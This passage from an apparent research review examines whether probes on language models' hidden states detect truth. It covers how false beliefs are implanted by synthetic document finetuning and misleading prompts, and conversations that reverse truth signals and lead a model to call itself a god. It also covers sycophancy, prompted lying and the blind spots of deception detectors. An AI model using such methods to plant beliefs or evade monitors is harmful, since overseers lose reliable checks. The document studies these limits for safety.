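| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the hidden state of the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
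| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The page views don't come from the model, yet they detect unassociated errors almost as well as the best probe. This suggests that the probes' success on those errors depends heavily on how well known the person is. On associated errors, page views and answer probability are no better than guessing. Sampling five answers and checking whether they agree also worked less well on associated errors, with an AUROC of 0.62 compared with 0.84 on unassociated ones.

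The probes did somewhat better than guessing on associated errors, so the hidden states must contain some information about correctness beyond whether the model is recalling something. The Volvo B58 question may be an example, since the probe gave the model's favoured answer a very low score. Still, with an AUROC of 0.69, the probe ranks nearly a third of pairs in the wrong order.

Cheang and colleagues also tried training the models to decline questions they would get wrong. LLaMA could learn to decline when it had nothing to recall (unassociated errors), but not when it recalled the wrong thing (associated errors). After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused only 28% of the questions that led to associated errors, about the same as its 29.5% refusal rate on questions it had previously answered correctly. When it was trained on associated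 errors instead, its refusal rate for new ones rose to just 33%.

### Why fame makes errors harder to detect

The mix of errors depends on how well known the subject is. For the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, LLaMA's answers were 5% correct, 1% associated errors and 94% unassociated errors. For those with the most, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated errors therefore made up about 1% of the mistakes about obscure people but 29% of the mistakes about famous ones.

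If users mostly ask about famous subjects, a detector's score on a general test set will overstate how many errors it catches in practice. Among the answers about famous people, a detector that perfectly separated recall from guesswork would pass the 52% that are correct and the 14% that are associated errors, so 21% of the answers it passed would be wrong. The detector would still be well worth having, because unassociated errors are more than twice as common as associated ones in this group, but passing it would not certify that an answer is true.

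These figures come from two small models without chat training, completing short factual sentences. Stronger models store more facts about famous people and should make fewer errors of both kinds, though the experiment can't show which kind would decline faster.

### Falsehoods that sound plausible

Azaria and Mitchell's probe, an early success, was trained on false statements that were often absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Such a probe might only be detecting implausible sentences. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* tested this by replacing the absurd statements with plausible ones.

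The researchers measured plausibility by perplexity, which is higher when a text is more surprising to the model. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 have a perplexity of 4. The researchers took a true sentence, such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 1", and computed the model's perplexity on every version with a different value. They kept the sentence only if the true version was in the tenth with the lowest perplexity. They then drew a false version from those with a perplexity less than 1.1 times that of the true one. The false statements often had lower perplexity than the true ones.

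For Llama 2-7b, probes trained on the old statements averaged 83% accuracy on old statements and 74% on new ones. Accuracy fell slightly for cities, from 92% to 89%, and sharply for animals, from 79% to 58%. Absurdity evidently helped the probes, but they did not rely on it entirely, since a probe that detected only plausibility should have done little better than guessing on the new statements.

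The probes did much worse on the models' own answers. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of a set of trivia questions and kept the questions that the model got right about half the time. Accuracy for Llama 2-7b averaged 56% to 59%, depending on the layer, compared with about 50% for guessing. Results for OPT-6.7b were similar. The right and wrong answers belong to the same questions, so a probe gains nothing from detecting how hard the question is or how famous its subject is. The poor result is what one would expect if the probes' better results had depended largely on familiarity. It may not hold for every probe. The probe in the Volvo example also compared answers to the same question and did far better, but on newer models and four narrow types of question.

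The wording of a true statement also affects the signal. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* altered statements without changing their meaning, by adding typos, translating them into French and Spanish, or reordering their words to sound like Yoda. In most such tests, a probe is trained on one type of statement and tested on another, so a low score may only mean that the probe doesn't generalize. The researchers therefore also trained new probes on the altered statements. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on simple, unaltered statements, and the scores fell steadily as the alterations raised the perplexity. The scores also fell on exam questions that the model answered correctly. A model can therefore answer a question correctly while its hidden states no longer clearly mark an unusually worded version as true.

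### Detectors that recognise the task

A detector can also do well by exploiting differences between the tasks in its test set. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found this with RAGTruth, a widely used collection of model outputs in which human annotators marked statements that the supplied material didn't support. The models answered questions from passages, summarised news articles and described businesses from structured data. For Llama-2 7B, 86% of the business descriptions contained hallucinations, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries.

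Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that flags every business description and nothing else, and it had an AUROC of 0.71. ReDeEP, the leading detector at the time, reached 0.73 or 0.75 depending on the version, and a probe like Azaria and Mitchell's reached 0.70. They then scored the first version of ReDeEP on each task separately, where the rule would be useless. Its AUROC was 0.64 for question answering, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for business descriptions, which is worse than guessing. ReDeEP's high overall score came largely from pairs of outputs from different tasks.

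A detector can easily identify the task from the hidden states. A linear probe perfectly identified the prompts for business descriptions, which contain data in JSON, a format for structured information.

To see whether anything more general remained, Dubanowska and colleagues tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on questions about Wikipedia passages from another dataset, SQuAD. The AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance level. This shows that a good score on one mixed dataset is weak evidence that a detector responds to hallucination at all. They point out that the study doesn't prove a general detector is impossible, and they expect detectors for narrower, clearly defined errors to do better.

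### Features that coincide with truth

Researchers can remove a shortcut such as JSON once they notice it, but Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* that other shortcuts are much harder to remove. Researchers need to train a probe on statements they can label with confidence, so the true ones tend to be widely believed, easy to check, asserted in textbooks and acceptable to say in public. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would score as well on such data as one that detected truth. But probes are meant to judge statements whose truth people don't already know, such as the claim that a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment, and the two probes could disagree on those statements.

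Mistakes in the labels make this worse. Azaria and Mitchell's data include the claim that humans have five senses, which is a common belief but not clearly true. If the claim is labelled "true", a probe for common belief scores better on it than a probe for truth.

One response is to include popular misconceptions in the training data, since experts can confidently label many of them false. "Commonly believed" would then match the labels less well. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that better data can rule out some alternatives to truth, but not all. "The people who made the dataset accept this" is especially hard to exclude because it matches every label by construction.

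Methods that don't use labels have the same problem. Burns and colleagues' method looks for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. Truth meets this requirement, but so does any other feature that a statement either has or lacks. For example, a statement with a 70% chance of being both true and commonly believed has a 30% chance of being false or not commonly believed. Consistency alone therefore can't identify truth. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b with simple statements and their negations, the probes met the consistency requirement almost perfectly, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%.

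Levinstein and Herrmann also tested probes trained with labels, using negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes, which had been trained on affirmative statements about several topics, did worse than chance. Adding 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data did not produce good results on negated scientific facts. They argue that keeping track of what is true could help a model predict text, and that whether models do so is largely an empirical question, so they don't rule out an internal representation of truth.

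### The case for a general truth direction

Later work has partly explained the trouble with negation. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning the probes almost always scored false statements above true ones. A probe that detected whether the city and country belong together would behave this way, because a negated statement is true when they don't. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way handled negation well.

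The early layers therefore seem to respond to the association, while later ones respond to whether the whole sentence is true. This doesn't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they probed late layers, though in a different model. Poulis and colleagues also found that truth directions became much less reliable when checking a statement required several steps, as with "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five. They conclude that the directions work mainly for factual recall.

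Some probes transfer to material very different from their training data. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, and these classified Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* trained a classifier on the wording of the same number statements, and it got only 49% of the translations right, so shared vocabulary can't explain the transfer. But when probes trained only on "larger than" statements were tested on "smaller than" statements, accuracy was 7% for a 13-billion-parameter model and 55% for a 70-billion-parameter one.

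In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) offer the best explanation of why probes only sometimes transfer. They wrote four kinds of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences and facts within fiction. They also wrote a fifth set, descriptions of ethical and unethical behaviour. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the others.

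The same probes failed on two further tests. One involved sycophancy, where the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics. In the other, the researchers prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and counted its true statements as lies because they went against what the user had asked for. On that test, a probe that followed literal truth should have an AUROC near 0, and one that followed the user's expectations should have an AUROC near 1. The AUROC was about 0.55 on both tests, so on the second test the probes followed neither literal truth nor the user's expectations.

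A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues argue that hidden states contain both general truth directions and directions specific to one kind of statement. A probe trained on one kind of statement finds a mixture of the two, which may not work on other kinds. So a probe's failure to transfer doesn't show that there is no general direction.

This is a good answer to anyone who infers from a single failure that models have no general representation of truth. It is less effective against Levinstein and Herrmann's argument, because joint training may combine several narrow features that together happen to cover all the training sets. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and also warn that even a broadly trained probe could miss a new type of deception.

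Their data count the fictional sentence "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, although no such event took place. The sentence is true if read as a claim about Tolkien's novel. But a direction that groups it with "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" could equally be tracking what appears in texts. The result is evidence against the direction tracking narrow features such as topic or sentence pattern, but it could still be tracking whether a claim is widely asserted.

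### True, false and neither

Most probes have only two options, true and false, even for a statement about something the model has never encountered. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, propose a third. They write K for what a model has learned in training and define the status of a statement φ relative to K:

- φ is true if P(φ | K) is at least some threshold ζ.
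- φ is false if P(not φ | K) is at least some threshold ξ.
- φ is neither if both fall short.

On this definition, a statement is "true" if what the model has learned gives it enough support. P is something like an amount of support. Despite the notation, it can't be an ordinary probability, because Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reject the assumption that the values for a statement and its negation add up to 1. Both values can be low. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" might have support of 0.95, and its negation 0.02. For a statement about a city the model has never come across, both might be 0.1.

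Their probe uses three linear classifiers to detect signs of "true", "false" and "neither" at every token instead of only the last, and combines the results into three probabilities. They tested it on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. For the "neither" category, they used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Conventional probes often confidently classified these statements as true or false, even after the researchers modified the probes to let them abstain. The new probe did better, including on topics outside its training data. Its directions for "true" and "false" were also far from exact opposites, which suggests that a single scale from false to true is incomplete.

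The third category should help with errors like "Portland", where the model has no basis for the answer, but much less with "Chicago". If a model links Obama's birth to Chicago strongly enough, the claim that he was born there counts as true relative to K, and a probe that labels it "true" is working correctly by this definition.

The experiment also departs from the definition, because its "true" and "false" labels came from reference databases rather than from what each model had learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad criticise earlier work for treating the two as the same. In their example, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" should count as "neither" for a model that has never encountered Bissau, but a database labels it false. Their own training data have the same problem whenever a model doesn't know a real city or drug. Because every "neither" statement uses invented names, the probe may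 also partly be detecting unfamiliar names. They acknowledge that using these statements to represent what a model doesn't know needs further validation.

### Belief inside the model and support from its training

Raimondi and colleagues define a similar idea, internal truth belief, in their work on the D-Score. It is an ideal probe's probability that the available evidence supports a claim. But the two proposals differ on what makes a claim true. For Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, it depends on what the model has learned. For Raimondi and colleagues, outside evidence determines whether a claim is supported, and the internal belief is only the best available estimate of that. They would therefore call "Obama was born in Chicago" unsupported whatever the model has learned. But if the ideal probe gave the claim a high probability, it would not count as an internal hallucination, the kind of error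 their method is meant to catch. Cheang and colleagues' figures for famous people show how this could happen. If hidden states did not separate correct answers from associated errors at all, an ideal probe would assign 79% to both.

Raimondi and colleagues describe the D-Score as "a risk signal" rather than a direct test of truth. To test whether it responds mainly to errors the model can recognise, they discarded the hallucinated texts that the model failed to flag when asked directly. The AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73 for Llama-3-8B, but it stayed at 0.63 for a second model and rose only from 0.64 to 0.65 for a third, so the evidence for their interpretation is weak.

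Both papers therefore concede that internal signals depend on the information available to the model. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad include this dependence in their definition of "true". Raimondi and colleagues accept that a model may lack the information needed to recognise an error, and they count information in the prompt as support, as well as information from training.

The signals reflect the strength of a learned association rather than support by the training data, and an association can be strong even when the training data contradict the answer. For example, thousands of documents mention Obama and Chicago, but they do not entail that he was born there, as strict support would require. Nor do they make it probable, since many others give his birthplace as Honolulu. If a model nevertheless answers "Chicago", its internal signals may look much as they do for a correct answer.

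Experiments with altered wording also suggest that the signal doesn't simply measure support in the training data. Translating a sentence into French or adding typos weakens the signal, even though neither changes how well the training data support the sentence. The signal weakened less for some subjects, such as marketing and sociology, than for others, such as history, and the amount of training text on a subject did not explain the difference.

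Association can't fully explain the signals either, because probes still catch some associated errors, do better than chance on plausible falsehoods, and can handle negation in the middle layers. The signals probably reflect mostly how readily a model recalls a claim in a particular wording. They also seem to have a weaker component that separates true claims from false ones among those the model recalls. Tests on ordinary statements can't show whether this component follows the facts or what most texts say about them, because the two usually agree. Separating them requires changing what a model has learned without changing the facts, for instance by training it on falsehoods.

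## Experiments that move the signal while the facts stay fixed

In the two-worlds argument, the facts change while the model and its input stay the same. Experimenters can instead hold the facts fixed and change the model or its input, by retraining the model on falsehoods, replaying a strange conversation to it, or adding a false passage to its prompt. They can then measure whether the model's internal signals change.

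### Training a model on false documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Llama 3.3 70B treat false claims as true. They chose 24 claims in four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | An uprising against Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, failed in December 2024 |
| Earlier events with a false outcome | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer to join the LIV Golf tour in 2022 |
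| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square |

Each claim came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. A language model used the description to write 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages to make Llama less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. They then trained Llama to predict all this text, much as in its original training. This method is called synthetic document finetuning. In most experiments, each model was trained on only one false claim.

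The researchers compared it with two alternatives. The first was a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. Another model wrote 20 prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one. The second was AlphaEdit, which changes a model's weights directly. For example, to make a model output 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes, AlphaEdit finds a layer that links cake baking to 350°F and calculates a change that replaces 350°F with 450°F while leaving a large set of reference facts unchanged.

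To see how the model now represented each claim, the researchers trained a probe on 200 true and false answers to unrelated questions, such as whether a named airline was a company or an artist. They then tested it on questions about the implanted claim, once with the true answer and once with the false one. They counted the implant as successful only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

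By this measure, both prompting and document training succeeded for most claims that were not egregious, but worked much less well on the egregious ones. AlphaEdit performed poorly in the study overall, often changing one detail of a story without changing the rest.

Prompting and document training produced similar probe results, but the changes from document training were much more lasting. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have removed protections for abortion rights. The researchers used each method to make the model answer that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. They then told each model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense. The prompted model correctly answered that the amendment had been defeated, while the document-trained model still answered that it had passed.

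Adding the same warning to the prompt also lowered the probe's measure of belief in the implanted claims, and the drop was larger when the claims had been implanted by prompting than by document training. A probe reading taken without the warning would not have shown which model was about to change its answer.

### Looking for any trace of the falsehood

A probe trained on ordinary facts could miss a subtler difference between implanted falsehoods and genuine knowledge. Slocum and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones by the same method, and added 20 topics on which the model had no special training. They trained a linear probe to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. Because some implanted claims were true, the probe could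 not succeed merely by detecting that a claim came from synthetic documents.

This probe caught most of the implanted falsehoods, including the egregious ones. But it missed all the false claims about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. When the researchers left the implanted true claims out of the probe's training, so that it could also use traces of synthetic training, it caught more of the false claims about earlier events but still missed all those about later ones.

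The claims about later events resemble the question about President Marsh. Training data that end before December 2024 contain nothing about how the uprising against Assad turned out. If a model is then trained on 40,000 documents in which the uprising failed, nothing it learned earlier contradicts them. The probe apparently had nothing to detect, although a nonlinear probe or one at another layer might have done better.

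The list of false claims for this group includes a coordinated attack on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, which really happened. The list may give the true version of that claim by mistake. But if the experiment itself treated a true claim as false, the group's result would be less reliable, because the group has only five claims. The three missed claims about earlier events don't have this problem.

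### Coherence as a partial check

The claim about gravity was harder to implant because it conflicts with more of what the model has learned. Textbooks, worked problems and accounts of planetary orbits all depend on gravity weakening with the square of distance, while very little depends on which golf tour Dustin Johnson joined. A model can therefore have a basis for doubting a claim that fits badly with the rest of what it has learned, even without access to the outside world.

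Coherence, the fit between a claim and everything else a model has learned, is an internal property that helps detect some falsehoods. Before any training, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to each false answer on multiple-choice questions. For most of their measures, this probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in how well training later instilled the claim. This is the best evidence in the study for trusting internal signals.

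Another possible explanation is that the synthetic documents left stylistic traces. They described their claims as surprising or unexpected more often than ordinary web pages do. The researchers found that the stricter probe responded partly to hypothetical scenarios and to whether something was normal or unusual, so it may have detected the documents' odd style as well as the falsehood of their claims. But style is a poor explanation for the first probe's results on egregious claims, because that probe was trained only on unrelated facts.

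Coherence has serious limits as a check, partly because a model may fail to apply it. The model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text. Slocum and colleagues also implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and asked it to look for contradictions. Up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning made little difference, and the model reversed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

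Falsehoods can also be made coherent. The implants worked better when the researchers revised the documents to agree more closely with the invented world and to state its claims more directly. Making the sources seem more credible, by replacing invented people and institutions with well-known ones, had no strong effect, and neither did removing them altogether. A notice at the top of every document, warning that it was synthetic and meant to instil a false belief, weakened the implants only for egregious claims.

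This matters outside the laboratory because some real errors are coherent too. If every chronicle gives the wrong date for a battle, as in the earlier example, that date will fit everything else the model has read. Many errors driven by association are coherent in the same way. Coherence would also count against a true discovery that contradicts the textbooks.

### Measuring factuality during a conversation

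Retraining changes a model's weights, so a change in its signals is perhaps unsurprising. But Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that a signal can reverse within a few exchanges while the weights stay the same.

They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They then trained a linear classifier to separate factual from non-factual answers using the model's hidden state at the answer token. Because they supplied both answers, they could measure how the model represented an answer it would not have given.

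Let φ(q, a) be the classifier's score for answer a to question q, before conversion into a probability. The margin score adds up the differences between the factual answer a⁺ and the non-factual answer a⁻ over all the questions:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Suppose "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 on the question about sound. The question then contributes 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, the question contributes −3, because the false answer now scores higher. A conversation that lowered both scores by the same amount would leave the margin unchanged. This property is useful because one of the conversations did lower the scores of both true and false answers.

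### Opposite day

In a warm-up experiment, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. The prompt then included two examples of the model complying, including a claim that all Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. The margin for other general questions shrank after the announcement and turned negative after the examples. The model's accuracy on these questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

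The classifier may have detected only which answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true answer but not on opposite day.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the classifier, adding opposite-day versions of the training questions with their factual labels unchanged. In these versions, "Yes, sound can travel through a vacuum" was the expected answer but was still labeled "non-factual". A classifier that detected only the expected answer would get those examples wrong, so the new direction had to separate factual from non-factual answers both with and without opposite day. They used this direction in the main experiments.

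The refit removes the effect of obeying this prompt. It can't rule out every direction that depends on the expected answer, because a conversation can change the expected answer in other ways.

### Consciousness and chakras

The main experiments replayed two conversations written in advance. One was a published exchange about whether a model is conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras, which some traditions regard as centres of energy in the body, and eventually called itself a god. After each exchange, the researchers tested the signal on general questions and on questions about the topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to see red.)

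In both conversations, the margin for general questions stayed positive, while the margin for questions on the topic turned negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way, as these accuracy figures show:

| Questions | No earlier conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
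| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | 0% |

Results on the general questions probably held steady because neither conversation called for different answers to them. A speaker who has just claimed to have experiences is committed to answering "yes" about qualia, but not to any view about sound in space. Opposite day was different because its instruction applied to every question. Refitting the direction doesn't explain the stability, since the original direction gave similar results in both conversations.

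The consciousness questions are a poor test of truth on their own, because philosophers disagree about the right answers and the researchers counted denials of experience as factual. The chakras conversation is more convincing because its false claims are much less open to dispute.

A similar reversal occurred when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself instead of using a script from another model. The effect was somewhat weaker in Gemma's 12-billion-parameter version, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little, so greater size didn't prevent the reversal. Burns and colleagues' method of finding a truth direction without labels did even worse, often scoring below chance after a long conversation, even on general questions.

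Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations and measured the signal after the answer appeared in the text. Their results therefore don't establish that this direction causes the model to choose one answer over another.

### A reversed signal still contains information

If false answers consistently score above true ones, anyone who knows this can reverse the scores to identify the true answers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) similarly notes that a probe doing worse than chance doesn't by itself show that the information about truth has disappeared. When labelled examples of deception exist, it recommends training probes on both compliant and deceptive contexts, much as Lampinen and colleagues did with opposite day.

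This is good advice for anyone building a detector, and it guards against reading the experiments too pessimistically. But anyone using the signal has to know when to reverse it. A high score on a claim about chakras looks the same whether the model is in its usual state or has just declared itself a god. The researchers recognised the reversal in these experiments because they already had the right answers. The conversations also reversed the signal after a refit meant to make it more robust, so training a probe on one kind of deceptive context doesn't guarantee that it will work in another.

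### False passages in the prompt

Strange conversations are uncommon, but models regularly receive documents from search tools, and some of those documents contain errors. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, begin with a simple example. They asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, who was president of the United States. Without any other text, the model's highest-scoring first token was "Joe", with a score of 30.62 before softmax. When the prompt claimed that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the highest-scoring token was "Ol", the start of the false name, with a score of 45.28. (By the time the paper appeared, Joe Biden had left office, so both answers were wrong.)

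Zhou and colleagues treat these scores as amounts of evidence. They take the K highest scores, written a₁ to a_K, and define the model's epistemic uncertainty, meaning its uncertainty from lack of evidence, as

EU = K / [(a₁ + 1) + … + (a_K + 1)]

Higher scores therefore mean lower uncertainty. Applying the formula to each prompt's five listed scores gives 0.045 without the false claim and 0.033 with it.

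A weakness of this measure is that adding 10 to every score would lower the uncertainty without changing the probabilities that softmax produces. In this example, though, the probabilities also make the model look more certain after it reads the false claim. If we consider only the five listed tokens, the probability of the leading one rises from 98.4% without the claim to over 99.999% with it.

To test this on a larger scale, Zhou and colleagues took 3,000 questions, each with a supporting passage, from two datasets. A separate model rewrote the passages to include plausible errors. Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times with no passage, 15 with the correct passage and 15 with the altered one. For most questions, the share of correct answers was high with the correct passage and near zero with the altered one. The share varied more across questions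 when the models had no passage.

The researchers then looked at questions that a model answered correctly more than 60% of the time without a passage but less than 40% of the time after reading the altered one. On these questions, the distribution of uncertainty scores became narrower and shifted towards lower values. A useful warning signal would have shown more uncertainty, because the passage conflicted with what the model had learned. The shift was strongest in Gemma 3 12B and modest in Fanar, a model designed mainly for Arabic.

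Uncertainty also fell when a correct passage turned wrong answers into right ones. The score therefore seems to respond to whether the passage settles the question, even if the passage is wrong. The text in the prompt may fully support a wrong answer, such as the claim that water boils at 100°C on Everest, so low uncertainty would be reasonable in a measure of support but misleading in a measure of truth.

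The size of the problem is harder to judge. Zhou and colleagues selected only questions on which the answer changed. They left out those on which a model kept its answer despite the false passage, and its uncertainty may have risen on those questions. Their comparison also averages the lowest uncertainty scores in each response. These scores may come from words that are easy to predict, so the model could have been less certain about the tokens that state the wrong fact than the average suggests.

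Zhou and colleagues also trained probes to detect unreliable answers. The version that averages hidden states over several tokens had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.83 across three models and three question sets. But the questions came without passages, so these scores don't show whether a probe would detect an answer caused by a false document.

How much a falsehood changes a model's answers also depends on how it reaches the model. Slocum and colleagues described their invented worlds to models in several forms, and a fake web search result affected answers the most and a system prompt the least. Accurate search results also reduced belief in implanted falsehoods. A search tool can therefore correct false beliefs from training or override true ones, depending on whether the documents it returns are accurate.

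### Whether the signal follows the model's current role

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the signal follows what a speaker in the model's current role would take to be true. A language model learns from text by many kinds of speakers, and a conversation can indicate which kind should speak next. On this reading, the chakras conversation cued the role of a spiritual guide, and the signal then reflected what such a guide would assert, while what the model had learned about the world stayed the same.

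Their best evidence is a scripted argument in which two copies of a model disagreed about whether they were conscious. The signal switched back and forth depending on whose turn it was, which a lasting change of belief would be unlikely to do. When a user asked the model to review the chakras conversation for problems and the script had it criticise its earlier claims, the signal moved part of the way back. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had almost no effect on the signal, perhaps because it was openly presented as fiction and the model could tell it without speaking as someone who believed it.

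Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, found similar effects from a one-sentence instruction. They trained truth probes on uncontroversial statements from Wikipedia, using Llama 3.1 8B without instructions. Then they told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican and applied the same probes to 360 statements on topics such as climate change and election integrity. For claims that liberals were expected to endorse, one probe's median probability of truth was 86% without an instruction and 98% with the liberal one. With the conservative instruction it fell well below 50%, even though the facts behind the claims were the same.

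The probes' accuracy on ordinary facts mostly stayed high, although one type fell from 97% to 88% with the conservative instruction. Even with that instruction, many conservative claims still scored as untrue, and the model rarely denied climate change when told to respond as a conservative. The role therefore moved the signal mainly where people disagree, and less where the rest of the training text strongly favours one answer.

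Other evidence shows a model can play a role convincingly while its truth signal barely changes. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models speak as historical figures such as Charles Darwin. They measured the signal for claims the figure would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

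Prompting had little effect on the signal. Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers written in character also made its role-play convincing, but raised the score for these outdated claims by only 0.05. When a user challenged a claim, the trained model defended it 14% of the time. A more intensive method, which trained the model on a written description of the character's worldview and on self-descriptions in character, raised the score by 0.124, and the model then defended the claims 62% of the time.

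Coherence may explain why Sturgeon and colleagues found much smaller effects than Kozlowski and colleagues. The aether conflicts with modern physics, whereas a model's training text contains a lot of material on both sides of many political disputes. It may also matter that Darwin is plainly a character, as in the science-fiction story, while nothing in the chakras conversation marked it as fiction. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study tested them.

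Some changes in the signal don't obviously involve playing a role. Poulis and colleagues found that asking a model whether a statement is correct, instead of presenting the statement alone, changes the direction that a truth probe learns. The document-trained model in the Kansas example kept giving the false result when explicitly asked what it actually believed, which is hard to describe as temporary acting.

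Slocum and colleagues tested the difference between pretence and belief more directly. They trained models on conversations in which the system prompt stated that certain claims were false and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed that prompt, the models no longer gave the false answers, apparently because they had learned to pretend only when told to. By contrast, training on documents that carried a warning had implanted most of the same claims.

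Even so, it is hard to prove that an implanted claim has become a belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers can't assume document training has worked, because the worries about role-play and context apply to implanted beliefs too. Using a truth probe to check for the belief would be circular if the question is whether the probe detects the model's beliefs or those of a role it is playing.

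If the signal follows the role the model is playing, it should usually match the truth in everyday use, because a careful assistant's views on settled facts are mostly accurate. This would explain why probes predict correctness fairly well on ordinary questions. Developers could also monitor for conversations that have pushed the model into an unusual role, where they would have reason to distrust the signal.

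However, a model's usual role can change even when nobody tells it to play a character. Sturgeon and colleagues also examined models trained on bad medical advice, a kind of training known to cause harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects. In Llama 3.3 70B, only 6% of answers to open-ended questions became clearly harmful. But the signal for false statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible moved 0.28 of the way from the average for false statements towards the average for true ones.

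## What can be guaranteed once some answers have been checked from outside

Labelled answers, which someone has checked against outside sources, can expose a bad signal, such as the one that the chakras conversation reversed. With enough of them, it is also possible to limit how often false claims are accepted, however poor the signal is.

### Why a detector needs to see errors

The simplest outside help would be a supply of true statements. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked whether that would be enough to detect hallucinations. They adapted a framework that learning theorists have used since the 1960s to study how a learner could identify a language from examples.

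In their version, a "language" is the set of all statements true in one possible world. The detector has a list of candidate worlds, and one of them, K, is the actual world. An adversary reads out the statements of K one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, as long as every statement eventually appears. The set G contains everything the language model might output. After each statement, the detector can look up whether particular statements belong to G or to a candidate world. It then guesses whether G contains anything outside K, which would be a hallucination. The detector succeeds if all its guesses are correct after some point, even if nobody can tell when that point has been reached.

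Even with unlimited time and computing power and no mistakes in the examples, every detector still fails on many collections of worlds. For example, suppose the possible statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world n, only the first n statements are true, and in one further world every statement is true. The model outputs every statement, so it hallucinates in every world except the one where they are all true.

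The adversary starts by repeating statement 1. If the actual world is world 1, no other statement will ever come, so a successful detector must eventually guess "hallucinates". When it does, the adversary repeats statement 2 until the detector next guesses "hallucinates", then moves on to statement 3, and so on. If the detector ever stops making that guess, it fails in one of the numbered worlds. If it keeps guessing "hallucinates", the adversary eventually reads out every statement. The actual world is then the one where every statement is true, and the detector has been wrong infinitely often.

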